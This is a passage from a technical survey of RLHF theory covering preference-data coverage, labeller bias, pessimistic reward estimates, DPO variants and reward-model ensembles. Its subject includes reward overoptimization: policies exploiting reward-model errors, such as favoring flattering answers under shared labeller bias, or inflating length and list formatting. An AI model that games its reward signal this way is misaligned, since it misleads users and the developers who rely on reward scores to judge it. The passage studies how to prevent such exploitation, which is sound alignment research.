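Collecting more comparisons from the reference policy eventually covers the bad response, but slowly, because only about one pair in 500 includes it. Each comparison that does include it has a 27% chance of wrongly favoring it. It takes about 20 of these comparisons to reduce the standard error to 0.5, half the true reward difference, so developers would need about 10,000 comparisons from the reference policy. If they already suspected the bad response, they could learn as much from about 20 comparisons chosen to include it.

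More data on the wrong pairs may not help. Zhu and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which people compare one pair n − 1 times and another pair only once. In that single comparison, people prefer the worse response more than a quarter of the time. A policy that fully maximizes the fitted reward has an expected loss of at least 0.1 in true reward, however large n is.

Two responses can be ranked without being compared directly. If each response has its own reward and shares no features with the others, ranking them all requires comparisons that form a connected network. When people compare A only with B, and C only with D, more labels on those pairs can't determine whether A is better than C. Adding comparisons of B with C makes this possible.

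### Errors that more comparisons leave in place

The bounds assume independent labels. Rankings violate this assumption, because the 36 pairs from a ranking of nine responses all depend on one person's judgment. Zhu and colleagues prove that developers can still fit the pairs as if they were independent, as long as n in the bound counts rankings rather than pairs. Fitting the likelihood of the whole ranking is more efficient in large samples than fitting the pairs.

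Labellers' personal tastes cause a dependence between comparisons that is harder to remove. Suppose each labeller's taste for long answers adds a personal amount to the reward difference, and this amount has a standard deviation of 0.5 across the population. The average over 40 labellers then has a standard deviation of 0.08, even if each provides a million labels. Hiring more labellers reduces this error, but collecting more labels from the same people does not.

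The theorems also assume that rewards lie in a known range, and developers restrict the fitted rewards to that range. Without this restriction, the fit could assign an infinite reward difference to a pair on which all labels agree. If the range is too narrow, it causes an error that more comparisons won't remove. For example, if the true difference for a pair is 3 and the model allows at most 1, the fitted difference never exceeds 1.

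Careless labelling makes comparison data depart from the Bradley-Terry model even when people's preferences fit it. If labellers choose at random 10% of the time, no response can win more than 95% of its comparisons in the long run. With unlimited data on a single pair, the fitted reward difference is then 0.89 when the true difference is 1, and 2.8 when it is 5. The reward model still ranks the two responses correctly, but it understates large differences the most.

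Cyclic preferences cause larger errors. Suppose people prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, each with probability 73%, and compare the three pairs equally often. The best-fitting scores are all equal, so every predicted preference probability is 50%, which is wrong by 23 percentage points.

Realizability, the assumption that the true reward belongs to the fitted class, fails whenever the reward model can't represent a distinction that affects the true reward. For example, a model whose features don't separate correct confident answers from incorrect ones scores both alike, however much data it is trained on. Zhu and colleagues show that with unlimited data, the fit minimizes the KL divergence between the true and predicted preference probabilities, weighted by how often people see each pair. When no model in the class is right everywhere, the fit therefore puts more weight on accuracy for common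 pairs than for rare ones. Developers can enlarge the class to remove the error, but this raises log N and therefore the number of comparisons required.

A bias shared by all labellers is especially hard to detect, because the labels can fit the Bradley-Terry model perfectly. Suppose the reference policy gives a frank answer and a flattering answer equally often, and the frank answer's true reward is 0.2 higher. If every labeller overrates the flattering answer by 0.5, they choose it 57% of the time, compared with 45% for unbiased labellers. With enough data, the reward model scores the flattering answer 0.3 higher. At beta = 0.1, the learned policy then gives the flattering answer 95% of the time, compared with 12% for the optimal policy. Its true reward is 0.17 lower than the optimal policy's, and its regularized value is 0.18 lower.

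Held-out comparisons from the same labellers would agree with the biased scores. The statistical uncertainty would shrink toward zero, so a method that lowers scores only where data are sparse would not correct the bias. To discover it, developers would need another kind of evidence, such as checking the answers against the facts.

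## Pessimistic reward estimates

Pessimism addresses errors from sparse comparisons by lowering the estimated reward of responses unlike any that people have compared. This keeps a response from scoring highly merely because no one has judged anything like it.

### Why a lower estimate helps

The learned policy's loss in regularized value against a comparison policy π is

J(π) − J(π̂) = E_π̂[Δ] − E_π[Δ] − beta · KL(π ‖ π̂).

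The first average, E_π̂[Δ], is the main problem because optimization steers π̂ toward responses with large positive errors. If r̂ never exceeds the true reward, Δ is never positive, so this average can't add to the loss, whatever responses π̂ favors. The remaining term, −E_π[Δ], is the average amount by which r̂ underestimates the true reward of the comparison policy's responses.

To build such an estimate, start with the maximum-likelihood reward r_ML and a bound Γ(x, y) on its error that holds for all responses at once with high probability. The pessimistic reward r̂ = r_ML − Γ lies between r − 2Γ and r, so

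J(π) − J(π̂) ≤ 2 · E_π[Γ].

The factor of 2 appears because r_ML can underrate a response by Γ, and the penalty then subtracts another Γ. The right-hand side includes only the comparison policy's responses, so single-policy coverage is enough.

In the example of the rare bad response, suppose no comparison includes it. A penalty of 2 on the bad response, with almost none on the well-covered good responses, lowers its score from +1 to −1, its true reward. At beta = 0.1, the learned policy then gives the bad response once in 22 million responses. A penalty of 1 is too small to make the score a lower bound on the true reward, but it returns the bad response's probability to 0.1%, the same as under the reference policy, and cuts the regularized gap from 1.60 to 0.0009. A penalty of 0.5 leaves the probability at 13%.

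The same caution can suppress an excellent response. If the rare response had a reward of +1, the optimal policy would give it 96% of the time, and a penalty of 2 would lower the regularized value by 0.31. This loss is consistent with the bound because Γ is large on the optimal policy's responses.

### A penalty on the policy or on each response

Xiong and colleagues turn this argument into an algorithm for linear rewards, in two versions. Let z_i again be the feature difference in comparison i, and let Σ = λI + Σ_i z_i z_iᵀ, where a small positive λ makes the matrix invertible. The norm ‖v‖ = √(vᵀ Σ⁻¹ v) is large in directions where the labelled pairs hardly differ. With high probability, the estimated reward difference is off by at most w · ‖v‖ for any feature difference v. This restates the error bound for maximum-likelihood fitting, with a confidence width w of order √((d + log(1/δ))/γ²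 + λB²).

The first version penalizes the policy as a whole. If φ(π) denotes the average features of a policy's responses over all prompts, the learned policy maximizes

E_π[r_ML] − w · ‖φ(π) − ν‖ − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref),

where ν is a fixed reference vector. The second version penalizes each response and takes the Gibbs policy for

r̂(x, y) = r_ML(x, y) − w · ‖φ(x, y) − ν‖.

Their Theorem 1 bounds the regularized gap against any comparison policy π in the class by

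- 2w · ‖φ(π) − ν‖ for the policy penalty, and
- 2w · E_π‖φ(x, y) − ν‖ − beta · E_x[KL(π ‖ π̂)] for the response penalty.

With adequate coverage, these norms shrink as 1/√n, which gives a sample complexity of order 1/epsilon². Later analyses of pessimism reach order 1/epsilon.

The reference vector ν is necessary because comparisons determine only differences in reward, so they cannot bound a response's absolute reward. Developers would usually set ν to the reference policy's average features. The penalty then reflects uncertainty about how much better a response is than a typical reference response. The proof still holds after subtracting ν because the error at ν appears in both averages in the decomposition and cancels.

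In the second version, using a single ν for all prompts leaves features of the prompt, such as its topic, in the difference φ(x, y) − ν. The data can't determine the weights of these features because they are the same for both responses in a comparison. Using a separate ν(x) for each prompt avoids this, and the proof still works because the cancellation happens separately for each prompt.

The policy penalty gives the tighter bound because the norm of an average is never larger than the average of the norms. Suppose a policy gives very long and very short answers equally often, and their average length matches the reference. If the reward model puts too much weight on length, it overrates the long answers and underrates the short ones by the same amount, so it predicts the policy's average reward correctly. The policy penalty is zero here, but the response penalty is positive for both kinds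 of answer.

If ν is φ(π_ref), the first version also guarantees with high probability that the learned policy's regularized value is at least that of π_ref, however poor the coverage. This follows because the bound is zero when π_ref is the comparison policy. The learned policy's true reward is also at least as high, because the KL penalty is zero for π_ref and nonnegative for the learned policy.

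The response penalty is easier to run because PPO needs a score for each response, while the policy penalty depends on all responses to all prompts together. Xiong and colleagues also adapt the response penalty to DPO by adding Γ(preferred) − Γ(rejected) to the difference in log-ratios inside the sigmoid. When the preferred response is more uncertain, this margin accounts for part of the preference, so training raises that response's probability less. The loss uses Γ only for labelled responses, so the penalty's effect on other responses depends on how the network generalizes.

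### The worst reward model that fits the data

The policy penalty, w · ‖φ(π) − ν‖, is exactly the most that a policy's predicted advantage can fall when the weights vary within w of the estimate, in the norm that measures error on the labelled pairs. The algorithm therefore picks the policy whose worst-case value over all reward models that fit the comparisons is highest. This description applies to any class of reward functions and doesn't require features or a matrix.

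Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, replace the limit on fit with a price for fitting badly. Their policy solves

max over π, min over r′ of: E_π[r′] − E_base[r′] − beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref) + c · L(r′).

Here r′ is a candidate reward model, L(r′) is its average negative log-likelihood on the comparisons, and c is the weight on fit. The baseline policy serves as ν, and the data should cover its responses.

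The proof shows how the learned policy's own errors drop out. The learned policy's objective under the true reward is at least its worst case, which in turn is at least the worst case of any comparison policy π. Let r_π be the reward model that is worst for π. Rearranging gives a gap in raw reward of at most

E_π[r − r_π] − E_base[r − r_π] + c · (L(r) − L(r_π)) + beta · KL(π ‖ π_ref).

Let e be the root-mean-square error of r_π on labelled pairs. The first two terms sum to at most C · e, where C measures how well the data cover π relative to the baseline. A large e also makes r_π fit the comparisons worse, so the third term falls in proportion to e². The quadratic term outweighs the linear one when e is large enough, so the sum is bounded above for all e.

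If rewards run from 0 to R and N is the covering number of the reward class, choosing c of order √n and beta = 1/√n gives a gap in raw reward of at most

[√6 · (1 + exp(R))² · (C² + 1) · √log(N/δ) + 4 · KL(π ‖ π_ref)] / (4√n).

With 33,000 comparisons, this choice of beta is 0.0055, so small that nearly all the protection comes from pessimism rather than the KL penalty. The bound is loose at this sample size. For R = 1 and C = 1, its first term exceeds 1, the whole range of the reward, once log(N/δ) passes 115. A linear reward with about eight features is enough to reach that value.

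### Adding a supervised loss to DPO

The max-min problem is hard to solve for a language model, because the worst reward model changes with every change to the policy. Liu and colleagues therefore reverse the order. They look for the reward model with the lowest total of best achievable value and cost of poor fit, then take its Gibbs policy. For a fixed r′, the best achievable value is the average of beta · log Z(x) − r′(x, y) over the baseline's responses. By the DPO formula, this equals −beta · E_base[log(π/π_ref)], where π is the Gibbs policy for r′. Dropping a constant and dividing by c leaves the loss

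L_DPO(π) − (beta/c) · E_base[log π(y|x)].

The second term is the supervised loss for imitating the baseline's responses. If the baseline consists of the preferred responses in the data, the objective is the DPO loss plus a supervised fine-tuning loss on those responses. Some developers had already combined the two losses for practical reasons, and under this derivation the combination is a form of pessimism.

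The paper illustrates the benefit with three responses, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The only comparison in the data favors a over b. DPO's loss is lowest when b has probability zero, but it doesn't determine how the remaining probability is split between a and c. A policy that gives c half the time therefore minimizes the loss, even though the reference policy gives c only 10% of the time. Adding the supervised term, which rewards probability on a, moves all the probability to a.

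*Sail into the Headwind* (2024) proves that a single comparison involving a low-reward response can lead DPO and several related methods to learn a very poor policy, even when the data cover good responses well.

*Value-Incentivized Preference Optimization* (Cen, Mei and colleagues, 2024) derives nearly the same loss and proves a bound of order 1/√n for linear rewards. The bound includes the distance between the learned policy's average features and the baseline's. Single-policy coverage does not limit that distance, so the theorem does not fully establish the guarantee expected from pessimism.

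Swapping the maximum and minimum also requires a condition on the reward class. Liu and colleagues assume that for any two reward models, the class contains a third whose objective is no higher than the weighted average of their objectives under every policy. Linear classes satisfy this because they contain all averages of their members. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) argues that neural networks do not satisfy such convexity conditions, and proves that the guarantee can fail without them.

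Their counterexample has two candidate reward functions, one of them true. For one prompt, half the time the reference policy gives a safe answer with reward 1/2. It gives answers A and B with probability 1/(2n) each, and otherwise a worthless answer. The true reward is 1 for A and 0 for B, and the other candidate reverses the two. With probability at least 6%, no comparison includes A or B. Both candidates then fit the data equally well and have the same best achievable value, so the combined loss can select the policy that is optimal for the wrong one. With n = 33,000 and beta = 0.03, this policy gives B 99.8% of the time.

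A policy that always gives the safe answer has a density ratio of only 2, so the data cover it well. Yet the selected policy earns at least 1/16 less true reward than this policy for any beta up to 1/(2 log n), however large n is. A larger beta avoids that failure, but then a second prompt in the example causes a loss of order 1/log n, because the penalty stops the policy from concentrating on the better answer. The example assumes an unfavorable tie-break, but breaking ties at random would only halve the chance of failure.

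The original max-min problem handles this case correctly because A and B are each worthless under one of the two candidates, so the safe answer has the best worst case. The combined loss would also handle it correctly if the class were convex. The class would then contain the average of the two candidates, which gives A and B a reward of 1/2 each, fits the data equally well and has a lower best achievable value. The Gibbs policy for this average mostly gives the safe answer. Huang and colleagues avoid the convexity condition by replacing DPO's KL penalty with one based mainly on the chi-squared divergence.

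### A pessimistic reward model without a KL penalty

If the reward model is pessimistic, the KL penalty may be unnecessary. Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) test this in *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* with a method called PET. It fine-tunes an ordinary reward model against best-of-m sampling, which draws m responses from a base policy and returns the one with the highest score. At each step, PET lowers the selected response's score relative to a response from the reference policy, while a second loss term keeps the reward model consistent with the human comparisons. Sampling replaces policy training because no best-of-m policy can do better than picking the top-scoring response.

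Their theorem bounds the gap in raw reward by the same expression as the bound of Liu and colleagues, without the KL term. It applies to comparison policies that also use best-of-m sampling, with the same m and base policy. The proof assumes that the final reward model is the worst one for the policy it produces. This holds when the order of maximum and minimum makes no difference, but the theorem has no condition ensuring that the order doesn't matter. The objection to DPO with a supervised loss therefore applies to this proof too.

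The experiments used models with about a billion weights to summarize Reddit posts. A larger language model judged how often their summaries were better than human ones. PPO gave these results:

| Reward model | KL penalty in PPO | Win rate against human summaries | KL divergence from the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Yes | 40.2% | 9.2 |
| Ordinary | No | 7.2% | 192.6 |
| Pessimistic | Yes | 36.0% | 11.6 |
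| Pessimistic | No | 40.8% | 114.0 |

Without the KL penalty, PPO ruined the policy when it optimized the ordinary reward model, but not when it optimized the pessimistic one. This is good evidence that PET removed errors that PPO would otherwise have exploited. The PET policy's win rate was only slightly higher than that of standard PPO with a KL penalty (40.8% against 40.2%), although the judge preferred its summaries 57% of the time when comparing the two directly. With best-of-64 sampling, PET raised the win rate from 32.0% to 39.2%.

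The theorem doesn't explain the PPO result. A best-of-64 policy makes each response at most 64 times as likely as the base policy does, but a KL divergence of 114 implies far larger ratios.

The second task was to continue film reviews in a positive tone, and its true reward was known. PET with PPO scored 98.3, compared with 95.0 for DPO and 91.8 for PPO with a KL penalty. A second PET run with another random seed lowered its average to 96.1, so that run scored about 93.9, below DPO. Adding the supervised loss to DPO lowered its scores on both tasks, from 38.8% to 34.0% for summaries and from 95.0 to 93.5 for reviews. Liu and colleagues had found the opposite when they trained two series of chat models.

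### How wide the penalty should be

*The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization* (2020) describes how pessimism reduces overestimation but increases underestimation. The penalty has to be large enough to keep responses from being overrated, but small enough to let the policy improve.

With the policy penalty and ν = φ(π_ref), the algorithm returns the reference policy unchanged whenever the confidence set includes the reward function that scores all responses equally. In that case, no policy has a positive worst-case advantage over the reference, and any departure from it incurs a KL penalty. If λ is negligible, this happens whenever the bound on the mean squared error is at least as large as the mean square of the predicted reward differences.

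A width that satisfies the theorem can easily be this large. In the earlier example with 4,096 features and 33,000 comparisons, developers who used the theoretical width would get back the model they started with, unless the error bound's unspecified constant is below about 0.3. They can choose a narrower width by experiment, but then the theorem no longer applies.

*Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) reports that training reasoning models more conservatively offline made them exploit a reward model more when training continued online.

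Computing a valid confidence width for neural networks is an unsolved problem. The linear formula assumes fixed features, but a neural network's features change during training. Cen and colleagues call confidence intervals for neural networks extremely difficult to construct, and Huang and colleagues say the difficulty of measuring uncertainty efficiently is perhaps the greatest barrier to using pessimism in language models.

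*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann et al., 2026) proposes that reward models should output a probability distribution over rewards. The pessimistic score is then −beta · log E[exp(−r/beta)], with the average taken over that distribution. For a normal distribution, this equals the mean minus the variance divided by 2 · beta, so the penalty grows as beta shrinks and optimization gets stronger. To use the formula, developers still have to estimate the distribution.

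*From Curiosity to Caution* (2026) measures how unfamiliar a response is to the reward model. A second network learns to predict the reward model's internal activations on responses sampled from the policy, and the method subtracts a multiple of the squared prediction error from each response's score. A large prediction error suggests the response is unusual, but it does not bound the reward error. A more common approach is to train several reward models and use their disagreement to measure uncertainty.

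## Ensembles of reward models as a measure of uncertainty

An ensemble is a group of reward models trained for the same task and used to score the same responses. Its members usually agree on responses similar to those in the preference data. On unfamiliar responses, their scores depend more on random choices in training, so they often differ. A pessimistic method can use this disagreement in place of a confidence width.

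### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Let r₁, …, r_K be the scores that K members give a response, and r̄ their mean. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining them:

- the mean, r̄
- the minimum, min_i r_i
- the mean minus a variance penalty, r̄ − λ · V, where V = (1/K) · Σ_i (r_i − r̄)².

The mean is a lower bound on the true reward only if the members' errors average zero or less. The minimum is a lower bound if at least one member does not overestimate the response's reward, and this member can differ between responses. The variance penalty gives a lower bound if λ · V is at least as large as the average error.

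In the example of the rare bad response, suppose that all five members correctly give good responses a score of 0. The bad response's true reward is −1, and the table shows three sets of scores the members might give it.

| Scores for the bad response | Mean | Minimum | Mean − 5 · V | Smallest λ that gives a lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, −1, −1, −1, −1 | −0.6 | −1 | −3.8 | 0.63 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1, −1 | 0.6 | −1 | −2.6 | 2.5 |
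| 0.9, 1, 1, 1, 1.1 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.98 | 500 |

When four of the five members overrate the bad response, a policy that optimizes their mean at beta = 0.1 gives it 29% of the time. Using the minimum or the variance penalty instead practically eliminates it. When all five overrate it, no rule helps much. The policy gives the bad response 96% of the time with the mean, 89% with the minimum and 95% with the variance penalty. Raising the penalty weight λ to 500 would fix this case, but then a standard deviation of only 0.1 between members would lower any response's score by 5 points.

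The minimum and the variance penalty also require the members' scores to share a zero point, which preference comparisons do not determine. If one member scored every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, the minimum would always be that member's score and the others would have no effect. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) prevents this by adding a small training penalty on the squared sum of the two scores in each pair, which pulls the scores toward zero.

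### Shared errors and disagreement

Suppose each member's error has variance s² over the reference policy's responses, and the average correlation between two members' errors is ρ. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, compare two quantities:

variance of the mean's error = s² · (1/K + (1 − 1/K) · ρ),

expected disagreement V = s² · (1 − 1/K) · (1 − ρ).

Adding members reduces the first quantity, but never below s² · ρ. In the earlier example with normal errors, where s and beta are both 0.1, a single reward model causes a regularized gap of 0.05. Averaging five members with independent errors reduces the gap to 0.01. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, five members reduce the gap only to 0.03, and adding more cannot bring it below 0.025.

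As the members' errors become more correlated, their disagreement falls while the variance of the mean's error rises. With five members, V averages 0.008 when the errors are independent and 0.004 when their correlation is 0.5, while the variance of the mean's error rises from 0.002 to 0.006. An ensemble can therefore look more certain because its members make the same mistakes.

Afrin and Shihab estimate that averaging four real reward models cancelled errors only about as well as averaging 1.5 independent ones would. They measured errors against another learned model, whose own errors would look like errors shared by all four, so the true number may be higher than 1.5. *When Do Better Visual World Models Make Better Plans?* (2026) reports a similar problem in planning systems, where at most 28% of the error was independent across models that differed only in their random seed.

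Which errors can show up as disagreement depends on how the ensemble members vary. If the members are linear reward models on the same fixed features and differ only in their random starting weights, training to convergence gives them the same weights in every direction that the comparisons determine. Label noise makes these weights wrong, but the members still agree. In directions where the compared responses never differ, the weights keep their random starting values, so the members disagree. Different starting weights can thus reveal gaps in coverage, but revealing label noise requires training members on different comparisons. Neural networks follow this pattern less exactly because their features also change during training.

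### Experiments with language models

Gleave and Irving (2022) ran the first test on language models in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*. They fine-tuned each ensemble member from the same pretrained model, with a new final layer and a random half of the comparisons. The members' disagreement had a rank correlation of at most 0.36 with the actual error. Asking people to label the pairs with the most disagreement worked no better than choosing pairs at random. They suspected that the shared pretrained model made the members too similar.

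Coste and colleagues obtained much better results in a simulation. They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the true reward and had it label pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. They then trained ensembles of five smaller reward models on these labels, with 7 million, 44 million or 1.3 billion parameters per model. The models in each ensemble were trained on the same data with different random seeds. In some runs, they flipped 25% of the labels to imitate disagreement among people.

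In best-of-n sampling, ensembles of 44-million-parameter reward models raised the final true reward over that of a single reward model by about 30% with clean labels and about 75% with noisy ones (up to 70% in the paper's abstract). Taking the minimum of the members' rewards or penalizing their variance avoided overoptimization for n up to 12,500, but taking the mean did not when labels were noisy. Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty also required a KL penalty, but a beta of 0.01 was enough. A single reward model required 0.2, which noticeably lowered its final reward.

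Eisenstein and colleagues used human preference data and found more persistent problems. They pretrained five T5 language models at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters, and fine-tuned each one five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. The models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out comparisons. Yet in best-of-16 selection, two models with different pretraining seeds ranked different responses highest more than half the time, for both summaries and dialogue.

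Summaries produced using an ensemble of five reward models with different pretraining seeds beat the starting policy's summaries in 90% of comparisons, as judged by a larger reward model. The win rate was 87.3% with five models that shared a pretraining seed and averaged 85.3% with single models. The aggregation rule mattered little, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was generally worse than the alternatives.

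The ensembles did not stop the policy from exploiting errors that all members shared. In the dialogue task, the share of answers formatted as lists rose from about 8% in the preference data to about 50%. Summaries doubled in length. People had slightly preferred longer summaries in the training data, and every reward model extended this preference to lengths far beyond any that people had judged. When the reward was factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

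The two studies are compatible. Randomly flipped labels don't favor any particular kind of response, so reward models trained with different seeds can fit them differently. A tendency to prefer longer answers is present throughout the data, so it raises the scores of the same responses in every member of the ensemble.

Later tests support averaging more than pessimistic rules. Afrin and Shihab used five reward models to choose among 32 answers to grade-school math problems. The mean chose a correct answer 10.0% of the time, the minimum 10.8% and the best single model 7.5%. The differences between rules were within the margin of error, and the policy rarely produced a correct answer, so the test could easily have missed a real advantage. Bakshi and Bose (2026) found in *Goodhart in the Planner* that ensembles helped on some robot planning tasks and hurt on others.

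### One formula for the three rules

Hahami and colleagues propose a reward distribution p that relates the three rules. They derive a score from p in two ways, which treat uncertainty oppositely.

The Bayesian derivation treats exp(r/beta) as the evidence for a response and averages it over p. The resulting policy is the Gibbs policy for the score

beta · log E_p[exp(r/beta)].

This score is at least as high as the mean reward, so uncertainty raises a response's score. In the table's second row, where four of the five ensemble members overrate the bad response, the score is 0.98 at beta = 0.1. Bayesian averaging of this kind therefore does not protect against overoptimization.

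Robust optimization gives the pessimistic score described earlier. It lets an adversary replace p with a worse distribution Q, at a cost of beta times the KL divergence from p:

min over Q of: E_Q[r] + beta · KL(Q ‖ p) = −beta · log E_p[exp(−r/beta)].

The calculation is the same as for the Gibbs policy with the sign of the reward reversed, and the worst Q is proportional to p · exp(−r/beta).

For an ensemble, the average over p is an average over its members. The pessimistic score approaches the mean as beta grows and the minimum as beta shrinks. The variance penalty with λ = 1/(2 · beta), or 5 at beta = 0.1, is exact when scores are normally distributed, but it is a second-order approximation for an ensemble. The exact pessimistic scores for the table's three rows are −0.98, −0.84 and 0.98. In the first two rows, the variance-penalized scores are −3.8 and −2.6, lower than any member's score,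 because the approximation is inaccurate when members differ by much more than beta.

The exact score exceeds the minimum by at most beta · log K, which is 0.16 here. It does not correct the shared error in the third row, because the adversary can only reweight rewards that some ensemble member predicts.

The formula holds for any p, but estimating p from an ensemble treats the members as independent draws from a well-calibrated distribution. Even if they were, a variance estimated from five draws would have a relative standard error of about 71%. The formula's λ also differs greatly from the values that worked in practice. Coste and colleagues used λ = 0.1 in PPO runs, while the formula gives 50 at their beta of 0.01. Hahami and colleagues suggest that a freely chosen λ may compensate for poor calibration. They also note that the adversary's penalty need not use the same beta as the policy's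 KL penalty, so the formula does not determine how pessimistic to be.

### A guarantee for an ensemble of DPO policies

Barla, Nevali and colleagues (2026), in *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution*, prove a guarantee for an ensemble whose members train on different comparisons. Their method, PEPO, divides the data into L disjoint subsets and trains a DPO policy π_ℓ on each. The final policy is

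π_out(y|x) ∝ min_ℓ [π_ℓ(y|x) · exp(−ζ_ℓ(x))].

Because each DPO policy has an implicit reward, taking the smallest probability is the same as taking the smallest reward and then forming the Gibbs policy. The term ζ_ℓ(x) is the average log-ratio of member ℓ on the responses in the other subsets, and it gives the members' rewards a common zero.

PEPO can sample from this policy without computing its normalizing constant. It draws a response from one member and accepts it with probability equal to the minimum divided by that member's term. It rejects more draws when the members disagree more.

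The theorem applies to the tabular setting, with X prompts, A possible responses and no features in common between responses. It requires

L = (7/2) · log(X · A²/δ), rounded up.

With probability at least 1 − δ and n comparisons, the regularized gap against any comparison policy is then at most of order

min{ √(C · M/n), C_max · M/(beta · n) }, where M = exp(R) · X · A² · log(1/δ).

This omits logarithmic factors and powers of R, the largest possible reward. C is the density ratio of the comparison policy to the data, averaged over the comparison policy's responses, and C_max is the largest value of that ratio. Both measure single-policy coverage. Developers don't need to know C, C_max, or the distribution that produced the responses. By contrast, DPO with a supervised loss needs a baseline policy that the data cover, and the version with a chi-squared penalty assumes that the responses come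 from the reference policy.

The proof uses the fact that label noise is independent across subsets. If each member has at least a one-in-four chance of not overrating a response relative to another, all L members overrate it with probability at most (3/4)^L. Making this unlikely for every prompt and pair of responses at once requires L to grow with log(X · A²), and the constant 7/2 matches the one-in-four chance. The rest of the proof follows the usual argument for pessimism. Each extra subset leaves less data per member, so the best L is the smallest that ensures pessimism.

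A single prompt with ten possible responses requires 27 subsets at δ = 5%. With about 10^470 possible responses of 100 tokens, the formula gives more than 7,500 subsets, and the factor A² makes the bound meaningless. Another problem is that the DPO loss doesn't determine the probability of responses that appear in no comparison, so the lower bound for an unseen bad response depends on which of the equally good solutions training reaches.

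The experiments show that the method is useful, but they don't test the theorem, because they used only two or three subsets and a faster approximation that combines the members token by token. Barla and colleagues trained on responses from many models, including GPT-4, and measured how often a policy's answers beat those of its starting model. PEPO won 76.1% of the time with Llama 8B and 87.2% with Mistral 7B. The chi-squared method won 70.7% and 82.8%, and DPO with a supervised loss won 69.7% and 72.4%. With the 7-billion-parameter models, PEPO did worse when it used more than two subsets.

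Splitting the data doesn't help against a bias that all labellers share, because every subset contains it.

### Uncertainty from a single reward model

Running several large reward models during PPO takes a lot of memory and computation. Zhang, Ton and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation*, estimate uncertainty from one reward model instead. Let e(x, y) be the d activations of its last layer, and let M be the sum of e eᵀ over all labelled responses plus a small multiple of the identity matrix. The uncertainty is

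U(x, y) = b · √(eᵀ M⁻¹ e),

where b sets the width. After inverting M once, developers need about d² multiplications per response, or 17 million at d = 4,096. This is negligible next to the billions of operations in running the reward model itself.

The formula resembles the norm in the linear theory of pessimism, but it uses the features of individual responses instead of the feature differences within pairs. If both responses in every pair cite a source, citations count as familiar under U, although the labels contain no information about their value. Zhang and colleagues prove that U plus a constant bounds the reward error for an infinitely wide network. Real networks are finite, and the constant does not shrink for familiar responses.

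In a simulation with a 13-billion-parameter model as the true reward, U rose as a 7-billion-parameter reward model's scores diverged from the true reward. Disagreement among three 3-billion-parameter models tracked this divergence less closely on summaries. With human preference data, PPO with a penalty based on U beat PPO with the 3-billion-parameter ensemble's penalty in 64% of summary comparisons and lost in 26%. On dialogue, it won 39.5% and lost 31%. But the U-based method also used a larger reward model, so part of its advantage may come from that model's better scores.

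*RewardUQ* (2026) compares several estimates under more similar conditions. They include ensembles of small networks on top of a shared model, ensembles of low-rank adapters (small sets of extra trainable weights), random dropout of activations, and a Bayesian linear layer whose formula resembles U but uses feature differences. The linear layer did best in most settings, though an ensemble of small networks beat it on one of three training sets. Starting from a model already trained to predict preferences mattered more than the choice of method. These tests used fixed comparisons, so they don't show how reliable the estimates remain when a policy optimizes against them.

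An uncertainty estimate based on one model's features also can't distinguish a correct answer from an incorrect one if the network maps both to nearly the same activations. An ensemble whose members had different pretraining may avoid this problem, because some members may have features that separate the two answers. An ensemble whose members share a frozen network has the same limitation as a single model.

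### What disagreement can certify

When members of an ensemble disagree widely, at least one of them must be wrong. If two members with a common zero differ by 1 on a response, at least one of them is off by 0.5 or more. Their mean may still be right, because errors in opposite directions can cancel.

Without further assumptions, small disagreement between ensemble members doesn't show that their scores are accurate. Afrin and Shihab show this by adding any function h(x, y) with mean zero to the true reward and subtracting it from every member's error. The scores stay the same, so no calculation from them alone can distinguish the original true reward from the altered one. In the table's third row, five scores near 1 are consistent with a true reward of either 1 or −1.

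The size of the disagreement within an ensemble can be misleading even when it ranks responses usefully, as *Right Ranking, Wrong Scale* (2026) found for a model of robot dynamics. The ranking is enough to choose which responses people should check, but a lower bound on reward depends on the size being right.

Developers need evidence from outside the ensemble to measure the errors its members share. Afrin and Shihab use two separate measures of quality, with uncorrelated errors, to derive a bound for best-of-n sampling. They tested it on 80 pairs of responses to math problems with known answers. The estimated variance of the ensemble's error was typically 0.017, but the allowance for sampling error was 0.61, which made the bound uninformative. They calculate that a useful bound would take about 100,000 pairs.

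## Why the KL penalty can reduce the data needed

The pessimistic method of Xiong and colleagues has a sample complexity of order 1/epsilon², so halving its guaranteed gap takes four times as many comparisons. This is the usual rate in statistics, because the error of an average falls as 1/√n. In 2024, Zhao, Ye and colleagues proved that the sample complexity for the regularized value can be of order 1/epsilon, so halving the gap takes only twice as many comparisons. *Fast Rates for Offline Contextual Bandits with Forward-KL Regularization under Single-Policy Concentrability* (Zhao, Ji and colleagues, 2026) attributes the first rate of this kind to a 2023 paper by Tiapkin and colleagues on pure exploration.

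### Where the faster rate comes from

Older proofs bound the suboptimality gap in proportion to the reward model's error. If that error has a root mean square of e on the reference policy's responses, and no policy's density ratio to the reference policy exceeds C, the gap is at most 2 · C · e. With n comparisons, e shrinks as √(log N/n), where N is the covering number of the reward class, so reaching a gap of epsilon takes on the order of C² · log N/epsilon² comparisons.

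The newer proofs use the curvature of the KL penalty. Let TV be the total variation distance between π̂ and π*, the largest difference in the probability that the two policies give to any set of responses. Pinsker's inequality says that the KL divergence in either direction is at least 2 · TV². Theorists call this property strong convexity. Combining it with the exact formula for the two average errors gives

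E_π̂[Δ] − E_π*[Δ] = beta · KL(π̂ ‖ π*) + beta · KL(π* ‖ π̂) ≥ 4 · beta · TV².

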